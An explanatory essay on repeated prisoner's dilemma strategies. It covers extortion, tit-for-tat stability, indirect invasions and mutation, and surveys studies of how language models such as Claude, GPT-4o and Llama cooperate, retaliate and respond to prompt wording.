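An extorter that adjusts χ to increase its own payoff will raise χ against ALLC and lower it against the generous rule. The generous player always earns less than the extorter until χ falls to 1, so it can get the extorter to lower χ that far only if it accepts the smaller payoff.

Chen and Fu also list WSLS as unbending, but whether it is depends on the payoffs. By direct calculation with the usual values, an extorter averages about 2 against WSLS when χ is just above 1, and 2.36 when χ = 3. Extortion still earns less than mutual cooperation, but a learner that changed χ in small steps would increase it. When T + S is less than 2P, the learner would reduce χ instead. Chen and Fu found that WSLS can even outscore an extorter in such games.

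The same approach can work on learners that have never tried extortion. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) finds that a fixed unbending player can steer a learner with a reactive strategy towards cooperation in the donation game. This fits the coin-splitting experiment by Piche and colleagues, in which a language model trained only for its own reward learned to cooperate with a frozen reciprocator. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) finds that, in a population on a network, the share of players using an unbending rule stayed almost constant as extorters raised χ.

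To teach cooperation, a rule must reward a learner's first attempts at it as well as refuse to be exploited. If a learner that has been defecting against TFT cooperates once and then defects again, it earns 0 and then 5 instead of 1 and 1, so it gains 3 points. Against Grim, which never stops defecting once it has started, the same two moves lose the learner 1 point. Grim therefore can't lead a learner back to cooperation, even though it punishes exploitation more severely than TFT.

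### When holding firm fails

In a short game, the teacher can have too little influence over the learner. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund show that with the usual payoffs, memory-one partner strategies exist only if the continuation probability is above one half. Below that level, no rule can sustain mutual cooperation with a payoff-maximising learner.

The more slowly an extorter learns, the more TFT loses by holding out against it. Suppose TFT holds out against an extorter with χ = 3 until the extorter accepts a fair split. TFT earns 0.91 less per round during the standoff than it would by giving in, and 1.09 more per round afterwards. After a standoff of 100 rounds, it therefore needs at least 84 rounds of fair cooperation to come out ahead. If an agent meets each opponent only briefly, its developer may never make up the loss, although the extorter's later partners could benefit.

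If the extorter never adapts, holding firm gains nothing. TFT's payoff stays at 1 and the generous rule's at 1.40, while unconditional cooperation would have given either player 1.91. An opponent that is learning slowly can look the same as one with a fixed rule, so the firm player may not know whether waiting is worthwhile.

Which side can extort the other also depends on how fast each adapts. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), when two separate populations played each other, extortion emerged in the one that evolved more slowly. Because that population kept its strategy for longer, the faster one learned to cooperate with it. An agent whose rule is fixed during each game is still adapting if its developer revises the rule whenever earnings drop. An opponent that keeps its strategy for longer than the developer keeps the rule can then extort the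 agent.

### What purely selfish learning loses

The examples so far pair one learner with one fixed rule. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) let both players learn and varied the players' goals. Each player had a memory-one strategy and repeatedly considered a small random change to it. A selfish learner accepted only changes that raised its own payoff.

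The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), mostly accepted changes that raised the players' combined payoff when their payoffs were close, and changes that narrowed the gap when the payoffs were far apart.

In a donation game where a cooperating player gives up 1 so that the other gains 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. Most of the other runs ended in mutual defection. When one of the two learners used FMTL instead, nearly all runs ended in cooperation, even if both players started out always defecting. The FMTL player first cooperated occasionally, because both players' payoffs were equal and low. It then moved towards cooperating conditionally, which made cooperation profitable for its selfish partner.

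FMTL needed both of its aims, a high combined payoff and equal payoffs. A learner that optimized only for the combined payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and the selfish player exploited it. One that optimized only for equality got equal but low payoffs. A learner that combined fairness with self-interest did about as well as a purely self-interested one.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two ways of learning compete. Selfish learning won if players judged their results after fewer than about 20 learning steps, because FMTL's early cooperation hadn't yet brought any benefit. If they waited about 60 steps, FMTL won even when it started out rare. Selfish learning could still survive in some other games, such as those where two selfish learners already reached the highest combined payoff.

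The main danger for a purely selfish adapter is therefore meeting another one. It can do well with a partner that makes cooperation profitable, but two selfish adapters usually fail to reach cooperation by themselves. This result supports fixing an agent's aims more than fixing its strategy, because FMTL changes its strategy constantly. The simulations also gave FMTL accurate information about how each change would affect both players' payoffs. A real agent would have to estimate its partner's payoff, and a partner that understated its payoff could make FMTL concede too much.

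Experiments with people show how a concern for fairness can defeat extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired participants with a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. The extortionate program outscored every human it played but earned less than the generous one. McAvoy and colleagues analysed the more extreme programs and found that people cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds against either. By the last three rounds, people cooperated 85% of the time against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one, although full cooperation would have earned them the most against either program.

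The difference disappeared when participants knew that they were playing a computer. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result from a later experiment and suggests that participants in the earlier one may have had too little opportunity to learn. Human resistance to extortion therefore seems to depend on the setting. An AI agent trained only to maximise its own payoff has no concern for fairness.

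### Opponents that shape or infer their partner

An ordinary learner treats its opponent's current strategy as fixed when it updates its own. An agent that uses opponent shaping instead chooses its moves to steer the opponent's learning in its own favour. An early example was the 2018 algorithm LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which accounted for the opponent's next update when adjusting its own strategy. McAvoy and colleagues note that looking ahead in this way requires a lot of information about the opponent.

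Piche and colleagues (2025) used a later method from this line of work, Advantage Alignment, to train their reciprocating language model. The shaping took place during training. Once the researchers froze the model, a new learner could adapt to it but couldn't influence its weights.

A fixed rule therefore can't be shaped in the strict sense, because it has no learning process to steer. A shaping agent can at most find the best reply to it, as any patient prober could. This is an advantage over an agent that keeps training on its interactions, but it doesn't protect a rule if the best reply is to exploit it.

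An agent can also learn without changing its weights. A language model that receives the history of play in its prompt can infer its partner's rule and change its moves within the same game. A firm reciprocator may therefore be able to teach it to cooperate, and an extorter may be able to take advantage of it. Frozen weights alone don't give an agent the protection of a fixed strategy, so a developer who wants that protection has to test how the agent responds over a long game.

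Training can also prepare a rule for many kinds of opponent. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a reciprocal rule with two rounds of memory that outperformed a wide range of strategies in pairs while earning high payoffs. But success against a known range of opponents may not carry over to others. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary (2025) of that study describes the winners as nice, reciprocal, clever, slightly envious and able to adapt to their surroundings. Slight envy, which a generous partner lacks, may help in a mixed field where some opponents never learn to cooperate.

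## When a population of cooperators can be invaded

In a population, mutants with other rules keep appearing at random, and any that gets a higher payoff than the residents spreads, so a fixed rule's weaknesses can be exploited without an opponent having to search for them. Some mutants can invade a population of cooperators directly, while others succeed only after a harmless mutant has made the population more vulnerable.

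### When tit-for-tat keeps defectors out

A mutant that arrives in a TFT population meets almost nobody but TFT players. If it cooperates throughout, it earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). If it always defects, it earns T once and P from then on. Defection therefore brings no advantage if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A mutant that alternates, starting with defection, earns T and S in turn, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). This brings no advantage if

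R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

No other mutant needs checking. After defecting, a mutant can return to cooperation or defect again, and if it defects again it faces exactly the same choice in the next round. The best exploiter therefore returns either at once or never. TFT resists every direct invasion when δ is at least the larger of the two thresholds:

δ ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)].

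With the usual payoffs, the larger threshold is 2/3, so the game has to last at least three rounds on average. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, use the same payoffs and give 0.5 as the threshold above which TFT does better than ALLD, but an alternating mutant can still invade when δ is between 0.5 and 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, two TFT players earn 7.5 each. Against TFT, ALLD earns 6.5 and an alternating mutant earns about 7.8.

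When the game is longer, TFT is very hard to invade directly. If δ = 0.9 and the population contains only TFT players and defectors, TFT players earn more than defectors whenever they make up over 1/17 (about 6%) of the population.

### Invasion in two steps

TFT has no such defence against ALLC, which earns the same as TFT when nobody errs and so can spread by neutral drift. A single ALLC mutant has a 1 in k chance of growing to k copies before it dies out. In a population of 100, one in 50 such mutants spreads to half the population, and mutation keeps producing new ones.

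Suppose a defector enters a population in which a share x plays ALLC and the rest play TFT. In a long game, it earns 5 per round from each ALLC player and about 1 from each TFT player, an average of 1 + 4x. The residents earn 3, so the defector does better than they do when x exceeds one half. With δ = 0.9, the game is short enough that the defector's first-round gain against each TFT player matters, which lowers the threshold to 44%.

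Defectors that can invade don't always take over, however. They exploit ALLC players, who earn nothing from them, while TFT players earn 9 from each defector they meet in the ten-round game. ALLC therefore declines faster than TFT, and as it declines, the defectors earn less. Direct calculation with the continuous-time form of replicator dynamics gives three possible outcomes for that game:

| ALLC share when a few defectors arrive | Outcome |
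|---|---|
| **Below 44%** | The defectors die out immediately |
| **44% to 89%** | The defectors spread, then die out |
| **Above 89%** | The defectors take over |

If ALLC starts at two thirds, for example, the defectors grow to about 40% of the population before they disappear. The remaining population is about 84% TFT, so the failed invasion restores most of the retaliation lost to drift. In a small population, though, the TFT players might die out by chance before they could recover.

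The same drift could happen among AI agents without anyone noticing. If a developer removed retaliation while simplifying an agent's code, the agent's results would not change as long as every partner cooperated. Only a test with deliberate defections would reveal the difference.

### Two standards of stability

In 1981, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton claimed that TFT is evolutionarily stable if the game is likely enough to continue. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, can be an ESS. The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Axelrod's standard requires only that no mutant earn more against the residents than the residents earn against one another. TFT meets it when δ is at least 2/3. An ESS must also win the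 tie-break against any mutant that earns the same, which TFT can't do against ALLC.

The problem affects every pure strategy because two copies playing without errors never encounter most of the situations their rule covers. A mutant can respond differently in one of those situations and still earn the same as the residents. If a third strategy creates that situation and rewards the mutant's response, the mutant earns more than the residents.

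Two other rules show how this works against TFT. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) retaliates only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) defects first and then copies its opponent. TF2T and TFT cooperate with each other. Against STFT in the ten-round game, TF2T ignores the opening defection and earns 27, while TFT retaliates, starting alternating defections, and earns about 23.7. TF2T therefore earns more than TFT whenever any STFT players are present. Once TF2T makes up about 65% of a mixture with TFT, a few STFT players can invade too.

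The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets out four versions of the stability condition. All of them exclude mutants that earn more against the residents than the residents earn from each other. They differ in what they require when a mutant earns exactly the same:

| Condition | Requirement if the mutant ties | TFT, with δ above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Axelrod** | None | Passes |
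| **Bendor and Swistak** | A resident earns at least as much against the mutant as the mutant's copy does | Passes |
| **Maynard Smith (ESS)** | A resident earns strictly more against the mutant than the mutant's copy does | Fails because of ALLC |
| **Boyd and Lorberbaum** | A resident earns at least as much as the mutant against every third strategy | Fails because of TF2T and STFT |

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak distinguished strong from weak stability in 1995. Under strong stability, invaders decline, while under weak stability they may persist but can't reduce the residents' share of the population. In their 2001 paper, they note that weak stability is the most any strategy can achieve in a repeated game of this kind.

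Even weak stability depends on how players change their strategies. Suppose the population is 90% TFT, 5% TF2T and 5% STFT. In the ten-round game, TF2T scores about 29.9, TFT 29.7 and STFT 25.8. Under replicator dynamics, TFT's share still grows because it earns more than the average of 29.5. But if everyone copied the highest scorer, the whole population would switch to TF2T. An opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation earns about 40.5 against TF2T, which never retaliates because the opponent never defects twice in a row. Developers who adopted the top-ranked strategy could therefore make their agents easier to exploit.

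According to Bendor and Swistak, a strategy can be stable under every process that favours higher payoffs only if it also punishes players for what they do to others. To do this, agents would need to observe one another's games. All the strategies discussed so far respond only to what happens in their own games, so they cannot be stable under every such process.

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), Bendor and Swistak reject part of Axelrod's account of reciprocity but find that retaliatory forms of conditional cooperation do have an evolutionary advantage. In the ten-round game, for instance, TFT can resist ALLD when it makes up just over 6% of the population, whereas ALLD must make up more than 94% to resist TFT.

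### How errors break the tie

Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument depends on some situations never arising. If players sometimes make mistakes, every sequence of moves can occur, and rules that would tie without mistakes earn different amounts. The effect on a cooperative population depends on how its rule handles mistakes.

For TFT the change is harmful. A TFT player meeting an ALLC player retaliates once after each of ALLC's mistakes, and because ALLC never retaliates, cooperation then resumes. Two TFT players have no such way out. The following long-run payoffs come from direct calculation with implementation errors:

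| Player | Meeting | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | TFT | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **ALLC** | TFT | 2.96 | 2.64 |
| **CTFT** | CTFT | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| **ALLC** | CTFT | 2.96 | 2.68 |

ALLC no longer depends on random drift to spread among TFT players. At ε = 0.01, selection increases its share to about 97% of the population, where the two strategies earn the same payoff. Defectors can invade at a much lower share of ALLC.

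Among CTFT players, ALLC earns slightly less than the residents. After its own mistake, an ALLC player cooperates while its partner punishes it, just as a CTFT player would. After its partner's mistake, it still cooperates and earns 3, whereas a CTFT player would defect while the partner accepts punishment, and earn 5. ALLC therefore earns 2 points less than a CTFT player for every mistake its partner makes, or 0.02 less a round at ε = 0.01. Selection therefore works against ALLC, whereas in an error-free TFT population only chance limits its spread.

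*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* generalises this result. When mistakes are always possible, a pure strategy can be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes eventually produce every situation, so a mutant that responds differently in any of them will do worse. Boyd's modified TFT and ALLD both meet this condition, so errors can stabilise defection as well as cooperation.

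The result covers implementation errors and doesn't require a particular error rate, but higher rates require longer games. By direct calculation with the usual payoffs, CTFT is the strict best reply to itself when δ exceeds a threshold, which is just above 2/3 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.75 at ε = 0.1. If ε exceeds about 0.27, no game is long enough, because retaliation becomes too unreliable to deter defection.

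CTFT loses this protection when the only errors are misreadings, because it then plays exactly like TFT. At ε = 0.01, an ALLC mutant earns 2.97 against CTFT, while CTFT players earn 2.25 against one another, so ALLC spreads easily.

*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) also suggests that the absence of an ESS may be a technicality that depends on the unrealistic assumption that players never make mistakes. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes make some conditionally cooperative strategies stable against small disturbances, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high compared with its cost.

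### Why no strategy wins for good

The two-step route from TFT to ALLD in a game without errors is an example of what García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call an indirect invasion. A neutral mutant spreads by chance, which allows a second mutant to invade when it couldn't have done so alone. García and van Veelen had proved in earlier work that, without errors, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded this way. Greater intelligence or memory can't prevent all such invasions, because the proof covers every deterministic strategy, including those too complex for any computer to run.

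A population of defectors can't last forever either, because it can be invaded in the same way. STFT never meets anyone there who cooperates first, so it behaves like ALLD and can spread by drift. García and van Veelen introduce a rule that cooperates twice before it starts copying its opponent. In the ten-round game, this rule earns 27 against STFT and 8.1 against ALLD, while the defecting residents earn 10 from each other. The rule can therefore invade once STFT makes up about 10% of the population.

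To test whether populations follow these paths, García and van Veelen simulated strategies as finite automata. An automaton is a list of states, each specifying a move and the next state for each possible reply. TFT needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a move or redirect a transition, and automata had no fixed size limit. Each simulation started with ALLD and replaced the whole population every generation, with higher-scoring players more likely to leave copies.

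The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. In the runs that García and van Veelen show, populations of 512 and 1,024 players had a mutation probability of 0.0001, a continuation probability (δ) of 0.75 and a temptation payoff of 4. TFT can resist every direct invasion under these conditions, since the threshold for δ is only 1/3, but cooperation still collapsed. García and van Veelen report that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

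In a small population, even a harmful mutant can reach a large share by chance. In a larger one, selection removes harmful mutants more reliably, so the population spends nearly all its time in one Nash equilibrium or another. But neutral mutants can still drift in as long as the population is finite.

These simulations included no errors, so they neither contradict Boyd's result for CTFT nor show that errors would stop the cycles. García and van Veelen cite 1991 simulations by Kristian Lindgren in which cycles appeared even when players occasionally made mistakes. But Lindgren's strategies had a memory length of at most five, so none could track standing indefinitely as CTFT does.

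### How mutation changes the cycles

If cycles are unavoidable, how much time a population spends cooperating depends on which mutants appear. In a model with only ALLD, TFT and ALLC, *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* found that finite populations move from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that this set contains two cooperative rules and only one defector. In their simulations of such a set with 20 players, the population spent much of its time among TFT and ALLC players. Cooperation was lower when they included every deterministic rule that uses only the opponent's last move. A rule that cooperated once and then always defected could become as common as ALLD.

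In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found that cooperation in the donation game increased when mutation was more common, though it still hardly evolved when its cost was high. Their simulations had at most 200 players.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. The main simulations made these assumptions:

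- Players remember one or two rounds and play infinitely long games. Every probability of cooperating lies between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so some error is always possible.
- Each player usually chooses one partner per generation, though others may also choose that player. It then compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model and is more likely to copy the role model if the latter earned more.
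- A mutant gets an entirely new strategy. Each of its probabilities has a one-third chance of being at the minimum, a one-third chance of being at the maximum and a one-third chance of falling anywhere between them.

With 1,000 players and a mutation probability of 0.01, strategies with one round of memory reached the maximum average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas that Nowak tested. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that maximum requires full cooperation. In games where players earn more by taking turns, players came to alternate. Strategies with two rounds of memory also solved the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, while one-round strategies often settled on a worse outcome.

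Large populations can sustain cooperation even when it costs almost as much as it gives. In a donation game with a cost of 20/21 of the benefit, GTFT can safely forgive fewer than one defection in 20. At that cost, Nowak's populations of 100 reached a median of 54% of the maximum payoff, while populations of 1,000 reached 97% and populations of 10,000 reached 99%. In other simulations, cooperation remained high at costs up to 0.997 of the benefit.

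A higher mutation rate helps populations of defectors become cooperative, because they have to wait for mutants that play something like tit-for-tat (TFT) to appear. Its effect on a cooperative population depends on the population's size. Nowak found that cooperation usually ended when reciprocators drifted towards being too lenient. More mutation shortened cooperative periods in populations of 100, but in large populations it maintained a diverse mix of strategies that slowed this drift.

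The three-strategy example suggests why diversity can have this effect. If mutation keeps 2% of a population at ALLD, TFT earns 0.18 more than ALLC in the ten-round game. Selection can therefore preserve retaliation, which would go unused without a steady supply of defectors.

Mutation favors cooperation only up to a point. With 1,000 players and strong selection, populations spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation probability was below 0.0001, and nearly all their time cooperating when it was between 0.005 and 0.05. Above 0.05, mutants arrived too quickly for selection to sort them, and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

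### Whether the two results conflict

Nowak's result is compatible with the cycles that García and van Veelen found, because Nowak measures a population's average payoff and they ask whether any strategy can persist permanently. If cooperative periods last 99 times as long as defecting ones, cooperation prevails 99% of the time even though every cooperative period eventually ends. Nowak also states that cooperation is never fully stable and reports swings between cooperation and defection when cooperating greatly reduces a player's own payoff.

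The simulations also covered different conditions. García and van Veelen's largest illustrated population was about the same size as Nowak's standard one, but it produced roughly one mutant every ten generations, while Nowak's produced ten per generation. García and van Veelen's players made no errors, and their mutations altered existing automata step by step. They argue that how players explore new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

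Nowak's conclusion depends heavily on that exploration. When mutants' probabilities came from the whole range without a bias towards the extremes, populations reached much lower payoffs. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) had found that replacing uniform mutation with reasonable alternatives reduced cooperation. Nowak's main simulations used a minimum error rate of 0.0001, a hundredth of the lower rate in the tables above. Nowak found that the results held at other error rates, as long as the rates were not too high.

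High average cooperation in such a population offers limited reassurance to a developer choosing a fixed strategy, because the players keep copying one another and trying new rules. A particular rule may disappear while cooperation continues, and a fixed agent can't switch rules unless its developer replaces it. New rules for AI agents would also come from developers or from language models asked to write them, and neither is likely to generate strategies the way Nowak's mutation process does.

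## How fixed a language model's cooperative disposition is

Most of the rules discussed so far fit into a few lines of code. A developer who relies on a language model's own tendency to cooperate needs to know whether it works like one of these rules, always giving the same chance of cooperating after the same history of play. In the first experiments, different models behaved very differently.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a script that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. It was nearly as unforgiving when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order or paid in dollars instead of points. But it went back to cooperating when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. The prompt also included the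 number of rounds, and a self-interested player has reason to defect in a game with a known end, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 was following a rule like Grim or maximising its score.

Some other early models forgave much more. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. The opponents did not respond to the models' moves, so the games measured how much defection each model tolerated, not whether it could restore cooperation.

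### Reading a rule from a model's answers

Pal and colleagues didn't wait for a defection to happen, but asked each model how it would respond to one. They called the options L and R and never mentioned cooperation. The fifty answers per situation give a memory-one strategy for each of the five models:

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
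| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Forgiver |
| **GPT-4o** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | WSLS |
| **GPT-5** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | between WSLS and Forgiver |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | GTFT |

Pal and colleagues found that all five rules are partners in an endless game. With a stopping probability of just 0.01, only GPT-4o's and Llama's rules are still Nash equilibria. Claude's rule, Forgiver, narrowly fails because always defecting (ALLD) averages 3.01 against it.

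Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of tournaments among the five models' rules, using answers from 15 versions of the experiment. Claude's rule came first in 12 of the 15. However, the researchers added no errors, and Forgiver handles errors badly when both players move at once.

### How each rule would recover from an error

When Pal and colleagues had every pair of models play a game of "at least 10 rounds", every move was cooperative, so the games provide no evidence about how models recover from a mistaken defection. The figures below are instead calculated from the elicited probabilities, and Pal and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes that two copies of a model have been cooperating, that one defects by mistake, and that no more errors follow.

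| Model | What follows the mistake | Rounds disrupted, on average | Points lost by each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | cooperation returns | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| **GPT-5** | cooperation returns | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | cooperation returns | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | alternating defection | no limit | 0.5 per round |
| **GPT-4o** | mutual defection | no limit | 2 per round |

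For comparison, two GTFT players with q = 1/3 lose 1.5 points each per mistake, and two WSLS players lose 2.5.

Two players using GPT-5's rule return to cooperation after a mistaken defection because the offender often defects again. When it does, both players defect in the same round, and both then cooperate. If the offender cooperated instead, the other player's retaliation would only swap their roles. Players using Gemini's rule reach mutual defection even faster but are slow to leave it, because each cooperates from there only 42% of the time and both have to do so in the same round.

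Some of these numbers are uncertain because they are based on only 50 answers. Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 after the other player had exploited it, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The average disruption could therefore last between 2.6 and 6.3 rounds. A 40% rate would also be above the safe limit on generosity, so an opponent could profit from exploiting the rule.

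It is even less certain that a model would keep to the same rule in a real game, where it sees more than one past round. When Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with the last two rounds in the prompt, some answers changed. Claude defected after it had exploited a cooperative partner, although it had always cooperated in that situation before. By direct calculation, a mistake between two copies of this two-round rule leads to a repeating cycle that averages 1.75 points a round, less than the 2.5 from alternating defection. Llama became more forgiving. Its copies would usually return to cooperation in the round after a mistake, but a player that always defects (ALLD) would average about 3.67 against it.

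### What one sentence can change

Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt giving the stopping probability, at values from 0.01 to 0.5. Claude's answers did not change at any value, although ALLD would average 3.67 against Forgiver at 0.5. Llama switched from its form of GTFT to Grim whenever the prompt gave a stopping probability. GPT-4o sometimes returned to cooperation after mutual defection, but the paper's tables give different frequencies for this.

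GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less as the expected game got shorter, as theory predicts. But none of their adjusted strategies was a Nash equilibrium, whereas Llama's Grim strategy was one at every expected length. A model can therefore adjust its cooperation in the predicted direction and still be exploitable.

Claude was just as rigid when the gain from defecting changed. In another set of games, mutual cooperation gave each player 10, and defecting gained a player x whatever the other did. Claude kept to Forgiver for every x up to 9. Against Forgiver, ALLD does better than a cooperator once x is above 5. At x = 9, ALLD would average 14 a round and Claude would average 4.5.

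The same model gave up Forgiver at once when Pal and colleagues added a sentence about how to play. The table gives the closest rule for some of the sentences they tried:

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Play like a pro."** | WSLS | Grim | Grim | WSLS | Grim |
| **"Maximize your own number of points."** | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | WSLS | Grim |
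| **"Exploit the other agent as much as possible."** | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD |
| **"Think about fair outcomes."** | Forgiver | ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| **"Accumulate many points, but do not exploit."** | ALLC | Forgiver | ALLC | Forgiver | Forgiver |

The instruction to maximise points is the most worrying, because the original prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points. Repeating this as a command made three cooperative models defect, and two copies of any of these models playing each other would earn about 1 point a round instead of 3.

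A well-meant instruction can also make an agent easy to exploit. When told to "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", Claude and GPT-4o stopped retaliating, and GPT-5 did not retaliate against 60% of defections. Pal and colleagues tested each of the three resulting strategies against a million random memory-one opponents, and every opponent earned more against the strategy than the strategy earns against a copy of itself. A developer who wants a fair agent that can defend itself has to tell it to retaliate against defection as well as not to exploit others.

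Even the format of a prompt can change how often a model cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave both players in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same strategic persona, written in different formats. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version and 23.0% with a descriptive one. The largest gap between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented past rounds clearly affected only GPT-5.2, by 6.2 points.

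The same change of persona format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27.1 points against four scripted opponents. The effect was larger between copies, probably because each copy responds to the other's extra defections as well as to the wording. DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive against a copy than against scripted opponents, so interaction doesn't always magnify the effect.

### Whether cooperation depends on meeting again

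When Pal and colleagues described a game with only one round, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected all 50 times. Gemini cooperated 8 of 50 times, and Llama cooperated every time. Llama's opening cooperation therefore doesn't depend on the prospect of future rounds, but Claude's, GPT-4o's and GPT-5's does.

Models other than Llama also cooperate without that incentive. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told open-source models that their opponent would change from round to round. Several still cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people in comparable experiments averaged 28.5%. Such a model may be a pleasant partner, but it is vulnerable to any opponent that can exploit it once and move on.

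### How a longer history affects cooperation

An agent in a long interaction may see dozens of past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds models could see, from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, players do best together by making high claims, but each is tempted to undercut the other. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.99, up to 500 rounds. The prompts asked the models to aim for long-term reward and to reason before each move.

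With seven models and four games there were 28 combinations, and in 18 of them cooperation declined as the history grew. Some of the results were:

| Model and game | 2 past rounds | 10 past rounds | 80 past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
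| **Llama 3.3 70B, public goods** | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, trust game** | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 were each perfectly steady in one game but collapsed in another, so developers can't assume that a model that cooperates in one setting will cooperate in another.

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because two copies that start by cooperating and make no mistakes see only cooperation, however long the history, and never have to respond to a defection.

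The content of the history matters more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. This suggests that past defections keep affecting a model's choices as long as they stay in the prompt. The number of rounds a developer includes is therefore part of the agent's strategy, much as q is part of GTFT. A short window makes the agent more forgiving but also removes the evidence against a persistent exploiter sooner.

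Reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 past rounds in the trust game, Llama 3.3 always cooperated when it gave only its move, but did so just 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-OSS-20B did almost as badly without it in the prisoner's dilemma. It averaged about 117 points a round without reasoning and 114 with it, while steady cooperation would have earned 200.

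Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which the training hadn't covered. Training can therefore make a disposition much more stable. However, 98% of the samples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate unconditionally, which would produce the same scores against a copy of itself. One would have to play it against an exploiter to find out.

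### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

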